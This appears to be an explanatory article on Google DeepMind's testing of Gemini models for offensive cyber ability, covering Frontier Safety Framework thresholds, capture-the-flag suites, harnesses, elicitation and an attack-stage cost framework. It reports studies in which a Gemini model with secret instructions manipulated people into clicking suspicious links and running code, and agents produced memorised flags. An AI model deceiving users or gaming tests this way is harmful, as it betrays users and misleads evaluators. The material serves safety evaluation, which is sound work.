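# Gemini's offensive cyber capabilities and Google DeepMind's cyber uplift threshold

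## How cyber ability is tested and what Google's thresholds mean

Google's research laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini family of general-purpose AI models. The models write and run software, and much of what makes them useful to programmers and security engineers would also help someone break into a computer system. Google therefore tests its strongest Gemini models for offensive cyber capabilities, meaning skills that would help a person carry out a cyberattack, and compares the results with a danger level it calls Cyber Uplift Level 1. "Uplift" is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what the attacker could do without it, often measured as money, time or skill saved.

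The cyber uplift threshold is part of the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), a set of rules for detecting and handling severe risks from Google's most capable models, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024. Gemini performed weakly in that year's cyber tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning line set below the threshold, and in October 2026 Google said it could not rule out that a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached the threshold itself. The meaning of these statements depends on how the tests work and on some fairly fine distinctions in the framework.

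### Flaws, flags and harnesses

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Suppose an online shop displays each receipt at a web address ending in the order number, and its programmers forgot to check who is asking. Anyone who changes the number can see a stranger's receipt. The missing check is the vulnerability, and an exploit is the code or method that uses it, in this case a short script that steps through the order numbers and saves every receipt. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and many flaws only crash a program, so nobody ever builds a useful exploit from them.

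Serious attacks usually need more than one exploit. The attacker studies the target, gets in, moves to more valuable machines, and finally steals or destroys something. Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain. A test can cover one stage of the chain or be an end-to-end challenge, in which the model has to complete every stage of a simulated attack.

Most tests of this kind borrow the format of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which security professionals use for training and competitions. The organizer hides a string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. In the shop example, the flag might be printed on an invented customer's receipt. Submitting the right string proves that the attack worked, so a computer can do the marking, which makes CTFs attractive for testing AI. But CTFs are less realistic than attacks on real systems, because the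 solver knows that a flaw exists, the target is small, and usually nobody is defending it.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to attack anything, even a practice target. For example, the model writes a command to list the files on a machine. The harness runs the command inside a sealed-off test computer and returns the list to the model, which then writes its next command. This loop may run for hundreds of steps.

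Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, through better prompts, better tools and repeated attempts. A model that fails a challenge when limited to twenty commands might solve it with two hundred, or with a prompt telling it to keep notes on what it has already tried. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. This matters for safety because a more patient attacker could draw out a skill the testers missed. Google DeepMind acknowledged this problem in its 2024 framework and listed better elicitation as future work so that it would not underestimate its models.

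### Solved if at least one attempt succeeds

A model's answers vary partly by chance, so it may fail a challenge on one attempt and solve it on another. Evaluators therefore often give the model several attempts and count the challenge as solved if at least one succeeds.

The effect of the rule follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

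P(solved) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A hypothetical model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts at a challenge has about an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and about a 98% chance in 200 (1 − 0.98^200). The model is equally skilled in both cases, and a reader who saw only the word "solved" could not tell it apart from a model that succeeds every time. The number of attempts also matters when comparing models, because a far weaker model, with a success rate of 0.1%, would reach the same 18% if its testers allowed it 200 attempts instead of 10.

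The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable when each one starts afresh on a clean copy of the target. The assumption fails if a fault in the test machines spoils a whole batch of runs, or if the model carries notes from one attempt to the next. A subtler mistake is to put an average across challenges into the formula. A model that averages a 2% success rate across ten challenges might succeed 2% of the time on each, in which case 200 attempts per challenge will solve nearly all ten. But if it succeeds 20% of the time on one challenge and never on the other nine, 200 or more attempts per challenge will solve only that one.

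Whether the rule is fair depends on the attack. Someone probing a copy of a program on their own computer can fail 199 times and lose only computing time, so the 98% figure is the right one. An attacker on a live bank network may get only one try before the defenders notice, in which case 2% is closer to the truth. It makes sense for a safety test to lean towards the generous count, because it is meant to find out what the model can do at all and should avoid treating an unreliable ability as absent.

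### Critical capability levels and the alert threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the latest of four versions listed on the company's safety page, is organized around critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable routes from a model to severe harm, then defines the CCL as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for one of those routes.

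A CCL thus describes the model before anyone adds protections. A model that reaches one can still be acceptable to release if its refusals, monitoring and account checks are good enough. Reaching a CCL also does not mean that harm will follow. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) notes that Google had chosen the levels conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

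Google tests models for dangerous abilities with what it calls early-warning evaluations, which are built around specific threats its staff have identified. The cyber evaluations include the kind of challenge described above. Google tries to give the model suitable tools, so that the tests measure the systems people are likely to build with it and not only the bare model. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added computing power at the time of use to the list of aids, which fits the fact that a model is more likely to succeed if it can make repeated attempts.

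The alert threshold triggers closer scrutiny of a model. Google sets it below the CCL to leave a buffer, because testing happens at intervals. If the threshold were at the CCL itself, a model could finish one round of tests just below it, improve through further training, and spend months above it before the next round.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, put figures on this buffer. Google aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts a finished model. Effective compute combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power in one measure. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. It wanted early-warning tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within that testing interval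 of a CCL. Version 2.0 renamed this "pass" condition an "alert threshold" and dropped the sixfold and three-month figures.

Under version 3.1, Google now carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of trusted testers. Later versions of the same model get a lighter check, with a full assessment only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

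Google has not published a numerical value for the alert threshold in any of the four versions. The sixfold figure from 2024 described an increase in training, not a test score, and no version states how many challenges a model must solve to reach the threshold. Since version 3.1, the threshold need not be a test score, because Google may also use expert assessments and other information. Outsiders therefore cannot check Google's conclusion by comparing a published result with the framework. Google may also adjust the threshold if progress outpaces the safety buffer. Under version 3.1, it may update the threshold after a model has reached it, provided that it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL.

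### What follows when a model reaches each line

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, analyzes the risk with internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. Most of these plans focus on applying the framework's safeguards early. In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before suitable safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols to keep the model from reaching a CCL unprotected. In version 2.0, it wrote only that the plan "may involve" a hold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) has no equivalent sentence, and neither does version 3.1.

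At a misuse CCL, such as the cyber one, the obligations are heavier and come in two kinds. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored. Deployment mitigations protect the version customers use, and can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, watching for misuse, closing accounts, verifying users and paying outsiders to find ways around the defenses.

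Google must then assess the remaining risk and support its assessment with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before any external release, including low-risk trials. For misuse risks, the deployment safeguards are required only for external release, so Google may keep developing the model and using it internally without them. If a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities.

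In its safety case, Google may consider factors unrelated to the model's own defenses, such as what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected, the extra risk from releasing Gemini may be small. This reasoning is sensible, but if every developer adopts it, each can point to the least careful of the others to justify a release. In versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google also concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

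### Four verdicts

A cyber assessment under these rules can end in four different statements.

"Below the alert threshold" is the most reassuring result. It means the evidence places the model far enough below the CCL that Google expects to test again before a model reaches it. The model still receives ordinary safeguards, but the cyber CCL adds no special requirements.

"Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached" means that a model triggered the alert, but closer evaluation found that it fell short of the CCL. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), in a passage reproduced on ConductAtlas' regulatory analysis page of the same name, reports that the model reached the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not "the levels of uplift required for the CCL". Supporting this conclusion requires evidence that there are tasks important to severe attacks that the model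 cannot do, even with good elicitation.

"Cannot rule out the CCL" means that the evidence that a model falls short of the level is gone or no longer convincing. The model may have the ability, or it may have solved the hardest tests available when nobody has built harder ones that it would fail. The statement does not mean that the model is known to enable severe attacks. The framework has no separate procedure for this case in the cyber domain, because its obligations apply to models that have "reached" a level. A cautious developer would act as if the model had reached it.

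"CCL reached" means evaluators found that the model has the ability. It may differ from "cannot rule out" only in how sure the evaluators are, so the same model could receive either verdict depending on the quality of the tests. All four verdicts describe the model's abilities before safeguards, not whether anyone has used it in an attack.

### How the cyber levels changed from 2024 to 2026

The verdicts also depend on how Google words the level, and Google has changed the wording twice. Some change is to be expected. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that Google helped found, calls setting clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk "inherently difficult" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The report gives two reasons: new vulnerabilities appear while engineers patch old ones, and abilities that count as advanced today may soon be common.

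| Version | Level for automated attacks | Level for help to attackers | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Cyber autonomy level 1: "fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | Cyber enablement level 1: "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks" | None assigned to specific levels yet |
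| 2.0 (February 2025) | Cyber autonomy level 1: "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on such organizations | Cyber uplift level 1: "cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" for high-impact attacks | RAND Security Level 2, for both |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | None | Cyber uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Security Level 2 |
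| 3.1 (April 2026) | None | Cyber uplift level 1: same wording as 3.0 | Security Level 2+ |

The 2024 version had two levels because Google saw two dangers. The first was that a model could fully automate attacks on poorly defended organizations. People with little expertise can already carry out such attacks, but automation could make them cheap and numerous. The second was that a model could raise a beginner to the level of an expert, so that an amateur could, for example, disrupt critical national infrastructure.

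Version 2.0 kept both levels but defined them by cost. To reach the level for help given to attackers, now called uplift, a model had to cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more compared with using the AI tools of 2024. If an attack cost $1 million with those tools, the new model had to reduce that to $100,000 or less. Google DeepMind also changed the typical attacker it had in mind, to "fairly well-resourced threat actors" targeting critical businesses, government bodies and infrastructure. A model that turned beginners into competent attackers while saving professionals little would have met the 2024 level but might well have missed this one. An advantage of the tenfold test was that evaluators could try to measure it, and DeepMind built a model of attack costs to do so.

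In September 2025 Google removed both the autonomy level and the cost figure, leaving Cyber Uplift Level 1 in its present form. This level is defined by additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempted attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack ten times a year, succeed one time in ten and cause $100 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model leads them to make twenty attempts and succeed one time in five, the expected harm rises to $400 million a year, of which the model has added $300 million. No version of the framework gives a figure for "severe", so it is unclear whether that increase would qualify.

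Making an attack ten times cheaper adds little expected harm if hardly anyone wants to carry it out, while halving the cost of an attack that criminals use every day might add a great deal. In that respect the newer test, which considers expected harm, is closer to what people care about. It is also much harder to apply, because it requires guesses about how many attackers exist, what they want and how defenders will respond. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as "highly uncertain" because historical data is lacking. Cyberattacks have a longer record than biological attacks, but there is no data on what attackers would do with a future model.

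Google DeepMind also changed the baseline in version 3.0, which measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI rather than against the tools of 2024. Taken alone, this makes the level easier to reach. If an attack costs $1 million without any AI, $500,000 with 2024 tools and $80,000 with a new model, the new model cuts the cost about sixfold compared with 2024 tools, but more than twelvefold compared with no AI. The other changes make the level harder to reach. Until September 2025, a separate level covered models that could automatically break into thousands of small, badly protected firms. Under the new wording, such a model counts only if those break-ins qualify as high-impact attacks and add up to severe harm. Google also dropped the footnote in which version 2.0 gave examples of high impact. It is hard to tell from the text whether the bar ended up higher or lower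 overall.

Google presented the revision as a refinement, writing in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) that it had "sharpened" its definitions to single out the threats that deserve the strictest governance. The redefinition was later disputed.

In version 3.1, Google kept the wording of the cyber level but introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), a lower tier for risks of significant but not severe harm. TCLs are easy to confuse with alert thresholds, which also sit below a CCL. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member of the research center GovAI, explains that an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a CCL, whereas a TCL is a separate capability threshold with its own risk assessment and safeguards.

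The new tier has no direct effect on cyber so far. Google defined one TCL for CBRN threats and another for models that can understand their situation and evade basic oversight, and said only that it may add more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes both CCL and TCL assessments for CBRN but only a CCL assessment for cyber. A model that gives criminals significant but not severe help therefore meets no formal cyber level, though it may well set off the alert.

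The stronger security standard, Security Level 2+, applies to cyber. The numbered levels come from the research organization RAND, which grades protection of model weights by the kind of thief it should stop. Google created Level 2+ by taking RAND's Level 2 and adding defenses such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock threat hunting to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google accepts that state actors might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that automated defense and social adaptation would limit the damage from a theft, and that even higher security is therefore probably not worth the harm to innovation.

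The GovAI reviewer welcomed both the TCLs and the higher standard but was less impressed by how the framework assigns responsibility for applying them. The framework does not name the people who make each decision or specify who can block a release, and it leaves the involvement of outside experts to Google's discretion. Google has published no number for the alert threshold or for severe harm, so much depends on the judgment of its own staff.

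## Gemini 1.0 to 2.0 on capture-the-flag challenges

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested the hacking ability of Gemini 1.0, the first generation of Gemini models. It came out in March 2024, two months before the first version of the FSF, so the company did not yet have a framework to compare the results with. The cyber tests measured whether the model could solve capture-the-flag challenges and whether it could tell if pieces of code had security flaws. Gemini did poorly on both. Google kept using the same capture-the-flag challenges for later generations, so they provide the earliest record of how Gemini's cyber ability grew.

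### Three suites of challenges

The easiest suite is InterCode-CTF, a public collection of 100 tasks that Yang, Prabhakar, Narasimhan and colleagues took from the practice site picoCTF for *InterCode* (2023). DeepMind used 81 of them at first and later 76, after removing five that need internet access, which it does not allow during tests.

Most of these tasks do not closely resemble breaking into a computer. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) lists 33 tasks in general skills, 27 in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), 19 in cryptography and 15 in forensics. Only four of the 100 tasks involve exploiting a flaw in a compiled program, and two involve attacking a website.

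The second suite has 13 challenges that DeepMind made itself. They are closer to real intrusions, because the model works from one simulated machine and attacks another. Inspect Evals, a public test library, now hosts them under *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* and lists their subjects as web application flaws, databases, password attacks, ready-made exploits and gaining extra privileges on a Linux machine. One challenge is labeled "idor", the usual abbreviation for the kind of flaw in the online shop described earlier.

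The third suite has 13 challenges based on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform for security professionals. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) rates the three suites as easy, medium and hard, corresponding to the skill levels of a college student, a graduate student and an experienced cybersecurity professional. The college-level rating for the first suite is a little high, since picoCTF is aimed at high-school students.

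*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first models, describes a simple harness for Gemini 1.0 in which testers gave the model a Bash shell, the standard text interface for typing commands to a Linux computer. On the in-house suite, the model had ten attempts at each challenge, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

### What Gemini 1.0 solved

The largest model of the first generation was Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Its scores appear beside those of its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the technical report on Gemma 2, a family of smaller Google models that anyone can download. There, Riviere, Pathak, Sessa and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, give these counts:

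| Suite | Google's rating | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | Easy | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| In-house | Medium | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack The Box | Hard | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

The original study reported a lower figure for Gemini 1.0 on InterCode-CTF, with 24 of 81 tasks solved. Removing five tasks cannot raise the number solved, so at least four of the 28 successes must come from a later run, perhaps with a changed setup. Either score was unimpressive for the time. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis on AI hacking agents, notes that Ultra only narrowly beat Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model from Salesforce.

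Bad luck is a poor explanation for the zero on Hack The Box. A model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt will fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time (0.95^10), so a single unsolved challenge is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. But if the model had that 5% chance on all 13 challenges, the probability of solving none of them would be 0.6^13, or roughly 0.1%. A fault that affects every attempt, such as a bad harness, is a much better explanation, and more attempts would not reveal it.

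### Where the runs broke down

Google concluded in *Gemini* that the models could solve "entry-level, tactical challenges" but struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning. A tactical challenge might need one well-chosen command, while a longer one requires the model to look around an unfamiliar system, guess where it is weak, test the guess, and drop it if it is wrong.

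Phuong and colleagues also found that the models often had the right next step among their likely choices but did not rank it first. Turtayev and colleagues cite this result to explain why repeated attempts help so much. A model that ranks the correct command third will usually choose another one, but over many tries it will sometimes pick the correct one, so its score understates how close it is to success.

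DeepMind tried to measure how close models were to solving the tasks they failed. Phuong (2024), in the July talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, described counting the "bits" of help a model needs to finish a task. If a human expert picks the best of eight actions the model proposes, the expert has supplied three bits, because 2^3 = 8. If the model would never propose the right action, the testers can take the probability p that it assigns to a human's solution and count −log2(p) bits. DeepMind hoped the number would fall steadily from one model to the next, so that it could predict when a model would start to pass.

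*Gemma 2* reports similar figures for related tests of whether a model could copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. Neither Gemini 1.0 Ultra nor Gemini 1.5 Pro completed any of the ten tasks, but 1.5 Pro made more partial progress. It reached 25 of 45 intermediate milestones, compared with 16 for Ultra, and needed 11,046 bits of help to finish all the tasks, compared with 13,026 for Ultra.

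In one InterCode-CTF forensics task, the solver has to find a flag inside a copy of a computer's disk. In a run that Turtayev and colleagues published, their agent, which used OpenAI models, took several attempts to get a useful list of the files on the disk. It then picked out the right entry, printed the contents and found the flag. None of these steps is difficult for someone who knows the tools, but the agent had to read each failed result correctly and adjust its next command.

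Runs of this type can fail for mundane reasons. Under the original InterCode settings, an agent could take only ten actions and received only the first 500 characters of each command's output. A file listing can easily exceed that limit, so the important line may be cut off. Turtayev and colleagues also found that their agents often located a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it, which is scored the same as making no progress.

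The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found other kinds of failure in a larger sample. Its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 logs of capture-the-flag attempts by nine models from two developers, which it does not name. One model kept switching between approaches. Another fell into repeating the same tool calls and comments. A third wrote its user a long, emotional letter of resignation, explaining that it could not continue without certain program files. The models studied may or may not include Gemini models, but these are the sort of failures one would expect from a model that plans badly.

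### Finding flaws by reading code

The vulnerability detection tests were multiple-choice questions about source code and required no hacking. For some questions, the model had to decide whether a function had a security flaw, and for others, whether a change to a program was a security fix.

Gemini 1.0 Ultra was right 54% of the time on DiverseVul, a collection of functions with and without flaws, and 59% of the time on SPI, a collection of code changes. *Gemma 2* describes results at this level as close to chance. Ultra scored 74% on SecretPatch, another set of code changes. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 58% on DiverseVul, 56% on SPI and 67% on SecretPatch. It also scored 60% on PrimeVul, a newer test, but only 51% on a version that pairs each flawed function with its repaired copy. Noticing that code looks risky is little help on that version, because both functions in a pair look risky.

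These scores don't show that the models were useless for finding vulnerabilities, because a function shown on its own often lacks the information needed for an answer. For example, a function that copies data without checking its length is dangerous if an attacker controls the data, but harmless if another part of the program has already checked the length. A human expert would ask to see the rest of the program or run it, and the test allows neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse than its predecessor on two of the three shared sets while solving more than twice as many InterCode-CTF tasks, so the code-reading tests were not measuring the skill that was improving.

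### Gemini 1.5 and 2.0

The jump from 28 to 62 solved tasks on InterCode-CTF had at least two causes, a better model and better elicitation. Phuong said that scores on most of DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests rose by about 20% from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to its successor, which followed two or three months later. When her team began deliberately trying to raise the scores, it gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks. She did not say how much of either gain came from the cyber tests.

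Google later confirmed the second cause for the cyber suites specifically. In a footnote, it wrote that Gemini 1.5 Pro's performance had "increased significantly" since the original Gemini 1.5 report, and attributed this to improvements in the harness and in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score therefore depended on when Google ran the test and how much effort it put into getting the model to perform well.

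Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) mentions Frontier Safety Framework evaluations but gives no cyber results. In its documents for the next generation of models, Google reported that the Gemini 2 family had improved significantly on the in-house suite, where Gemini 1.5 Pro had solved 4 of 13 challenges, but had made no further progress on Hack The Box.

By then the suites could barely separate new models, because two were too easy and the third was too hard. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that scores on the two easier suites hardly changed between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 and 11 of 13 challenges on those suites, and 1 of 13 on the third.

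Elicitation had also changed again. The newer harness prompted the model to think about its plan and adjust it, and let it run Python programs as well as shell commands. The number of attempts per challenge on these suites now ranged from 5 to 30, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2024. If a model solves a challenge on 5% of attempts, going from 10 attempts to 30 raises its chance of at least one success from 40% to 79%.

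### From low scores to low risk

A low score is reassuring only if the model lacks the skill being tested and attackers need that skill, and both assumptions were open to doubt in 2024.

The best evidence against the first comes from Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. With the basic harness and a single attempt, it solved 26, or about 30%, nearly the same rate as Gemini 1.0's original result. They then gave it more tools, more turns and a full record of its earlier commands, had it plan ahead and reason before each action, and allowed five attempts. GPT-4o solved 79. When a stronger OpenAI model did the planning, the total rose to 81. None of this took elaborate engineering, and the group concluded that the models could do much more than earlier studies had shown. Google's own security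 researchers had similarly criticized weak harnesses that June, in Project Naptime.

This shows that a model scoring 30% may be capable of more than 90%, but not that Gemini 1.0 was such a model. Turtayev and colleagues never tested Gemini, and their version of GPT-4o came out eight months after Gemini 1.0. Still, when they replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller GPT-4o mini for everything except planning, the system solved 71 tasks. It seems likely that a good harness would have lifted Gemini 1.0 Ultra well above 28 tasks, at least on this suite. The case is much weaker for Hack The Box, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a better harness, solved only one challenge.

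Refusals can also lower a score. In the UK AI Security Institute study, one model declined to engage in at least 30% of its attempts and used the flag-submission tool mostly to send apologies. Without reading the logs, its developers could have mistaken these refusals for a lack of ability. For its 2025 tests, Google examined the logs of at least one attempt from each of the three suites, used AI to look for cheating, and found no errors serious enough to invalidate the results. These checks would catch a broken test machine but could easily miss a model that gives up on a fifth of the challenges.

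Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. InterCode-CTF uses public challenges whose solutions people post online, where they can end up in training data. Turtayev and colleagues became suspicious when an agent occasionally produced flags from unrelated tasks and once used a web address it had not been given, which belonged to a different task. They then asked a model to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, though seven of those tasks were probably simple enough to solve on the spot. They concluded that OpenAI's training data probably contained part of the suite, which might also explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini. DeepMind's in-house challenges have some protection because the published files contain placeholders instead of the real flags.

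Some of the later improvement on InterCode-CTF might come from memorized answers, so the near-perfect scores of 2025 are weaker evidence of hacking ability than they appear. Contamination is not a reason to distrust low scores, since a model that fails with leaked answers would presumably fail without them.

The second assumption, that the tests cover the skills attackers need, is more clearly wrong. Capture-the-flag challenges leave out choosing a victim, deceiving its staff, staying hidden and using what was stolen. DeepMind tested deception separately. In experiments reported in *Gemma 2*, people chatted with what they thought was an ordinary assistant, which had secret instructions to manipulate them. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which solved no Hack The Box challenges, got 18% of participants to click a suspicious link and 14% to run obscure code in their browser. The rates would probably be lower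 in real life, because participants in a paid online study have reason to trust what they are shown. But many break-ins start with one careless click, and capture-the-flag challenges don't test whether a model can persuade someone to make it.

Phuong, one of DeepMind's researchers, called the challenges "toy examples" designed mainly for entertainment and training, and said the link between the tests and the threats they represented was "very rough". She thought the suites were not yet hard enough for a pass to justify drastic action. They lacked very difficult tests "at threshold", meaning tests that would show a model had become dangerous if it passed them.

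In *Gemini 2.5*, Google later treated poor results on the old suites as ruling out a model that can fully automate attacks. That is reasonable if the elicitation was good, because a system that cannot break into a small practice server is unlikely to break into a company unaided. But Google says the same results cannot rule out significant help to a human attacker, who could use the model for the stages that the challenges leave out and do the rest personally. To test for such help, DeepMind turned to a new set of 50 challenges covering more of the attack chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) gives the first published results, in which an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50.

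## DeepMind's evaluation framework based on the stages of an attack

The capture-the-flag suites of 2024 showed whether Gemini could break into a practice machine, but Google could not tell from the scores how much money or time a real attacker would save. Estimating those savings became urgent in February 2025, when version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework defined the cyber uplift level as a tenfold cut in the cost of a high-impact attack. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, which DeepMind published a month later, Rodriguez and seven colleagues try to work out what attacks cost and which parts of them AI could make cheaper.

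DeepMind's researchers argue that the main cyber risk from the most advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the time, money and skill an attack requires. Some parts of an attack have always been slow, expensive or difficult, which has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. For example, an expert can take months to find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it. If a model did part of that work, more attackers could find such flaws.

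Rodriguez and colleagues adapt the way statisticians measure inflation, which is to track the price of a basket of typical purchases. They propose a "basket of cyber goods", meaning a set of typical attacks, and four steps for tracking its cost: choose the attacks, find the stages that cost attackers most, test models on those stages, and combine the results in a "cost differential score". They carry out the first three steps, but instead of a score they give a color-coded chart of where AI might lower costs.

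### The seven stages

The stages come from the Cyber Kill Chain, a model that the defense company Lockheed Martin developed to describe how attacks unfold. Security teams use it to decide where in an attack they have the best chance of stopping the intruder.

| Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target, such as its staff, its software and known flaws in that software |
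| Weaponization | Builds or adapts the tools for the attack, for example by combining an exploit with hostile software |
| Delivery | Gets those tools to the target, for example by email |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run code or gain access |
| Installation | Plants software that keeps the way in open after a restart |
| Command and control | Sets up a hidden channel for directing the compromised machines |
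| Actions on objectives | Does what the attack was for, such as stealing, encrypting or destroying data |

Small attacks skip some of these stages, while shutting down a power grid would probably take all seven. In the online shop described earlier, the intruder notices the pattern in the web addresses (reconnaissance), writes a script (weaponization) and runs it to save the receipts (exploitation and actions on objectives). The intruder doesn't need to install anything or control a machine.

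In Lockheed Martin's scheme, writing an exploit is part of weaponization, and exploitation covers only its use. This distinction considerably affects the cost estimates.

### From 12,000 attempts to seven kinds of attack

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had cataloged more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The data covers activity on Gemini by known "advanced persistent threat" groups from more than 20 countries. These groups are skilled, patient and usually backed by a government. In most of the paper's examples, they used Gemini for fairly mundane tasks, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, researching the staff of target organizations, polishing deceptive emails and getting help with scripts.

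This is better grounding than most AI safety tests have, but the count covers attempts and doesn't show how many helped an attack succeed. Google could also record only groups that it recognized and that used its own product, so an ordinary criminal using another company's model would not appear. DeepMind therefore added two sources on attacks in general. One is a database of significant incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, and the other is a set of detailed reconstructions of break-ins from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns.

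From this material they chose seven typical attack chains:

- **Phishing** tricks people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files.
- **Malware** is hostile software, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.
- **Denial of service** overwhelms a website or network with traffic until it stops working.
- **Man-in-the-middle attacks** secretly intercept or alter messages between two parties.
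- **SQL injection** slips database commands into a website's input fields.
- **Zero-day attacks** exploit a zero-day vulnerability.
- **Cross-site scripting** plants code on a web page, where it runs in visitors' browsers.

The paper's seven attack categories overlap. It lists Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, as a zero-day attack, but Stuxnet was also malware. The categories also differ in scope, since phishing is a way to gain access, while denial of service is more or less the whole attack. A typical ransomware gang might use three of the seven in one operation.

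DeepMind selected seven attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion makes sense for a warning system, which should cover the areas where problems are most likely. But it also makes the sample unrepresentative, so a large fall in the cost of these attacks would not show that cyberattacks in general had become cheaper to the same degree.

### What each stage costs

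In DeepMind's framework, a bottleneck is a stage that presents a serious hurdle to the attacker. The researchers first drew up candidate bottlenecks from Mandiant's records. For phishing, the candidates included gathering information about the victim and preparing a convincing message with a harmful attachment. For denial of service, they included generating enough traffic, getting past filters and staying anonymous. The appendix lists candidates for all seven attack types except cross-site scripting.

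They then checked the candidates by surveying ten offensive security experts, all from Google. The survey covered thirteen attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm. Besides Stuxnet, these included the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, the WannaCry and NotPetya malware outbreaks of 2017, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 and the theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax.

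Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses, such as hardware, needed to repeat every stage. They assumed the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill who used no AI. They gave ranges and rated their confidence. They also separately estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the historical attackers' mistakes would not inflate the figures. For seven attacks, two experts made estimates, read each other's reasoning, and could revise their numbers. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented anonymously.

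For the survey, a bottleneck was any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Stage | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.2% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.3% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 8.3% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

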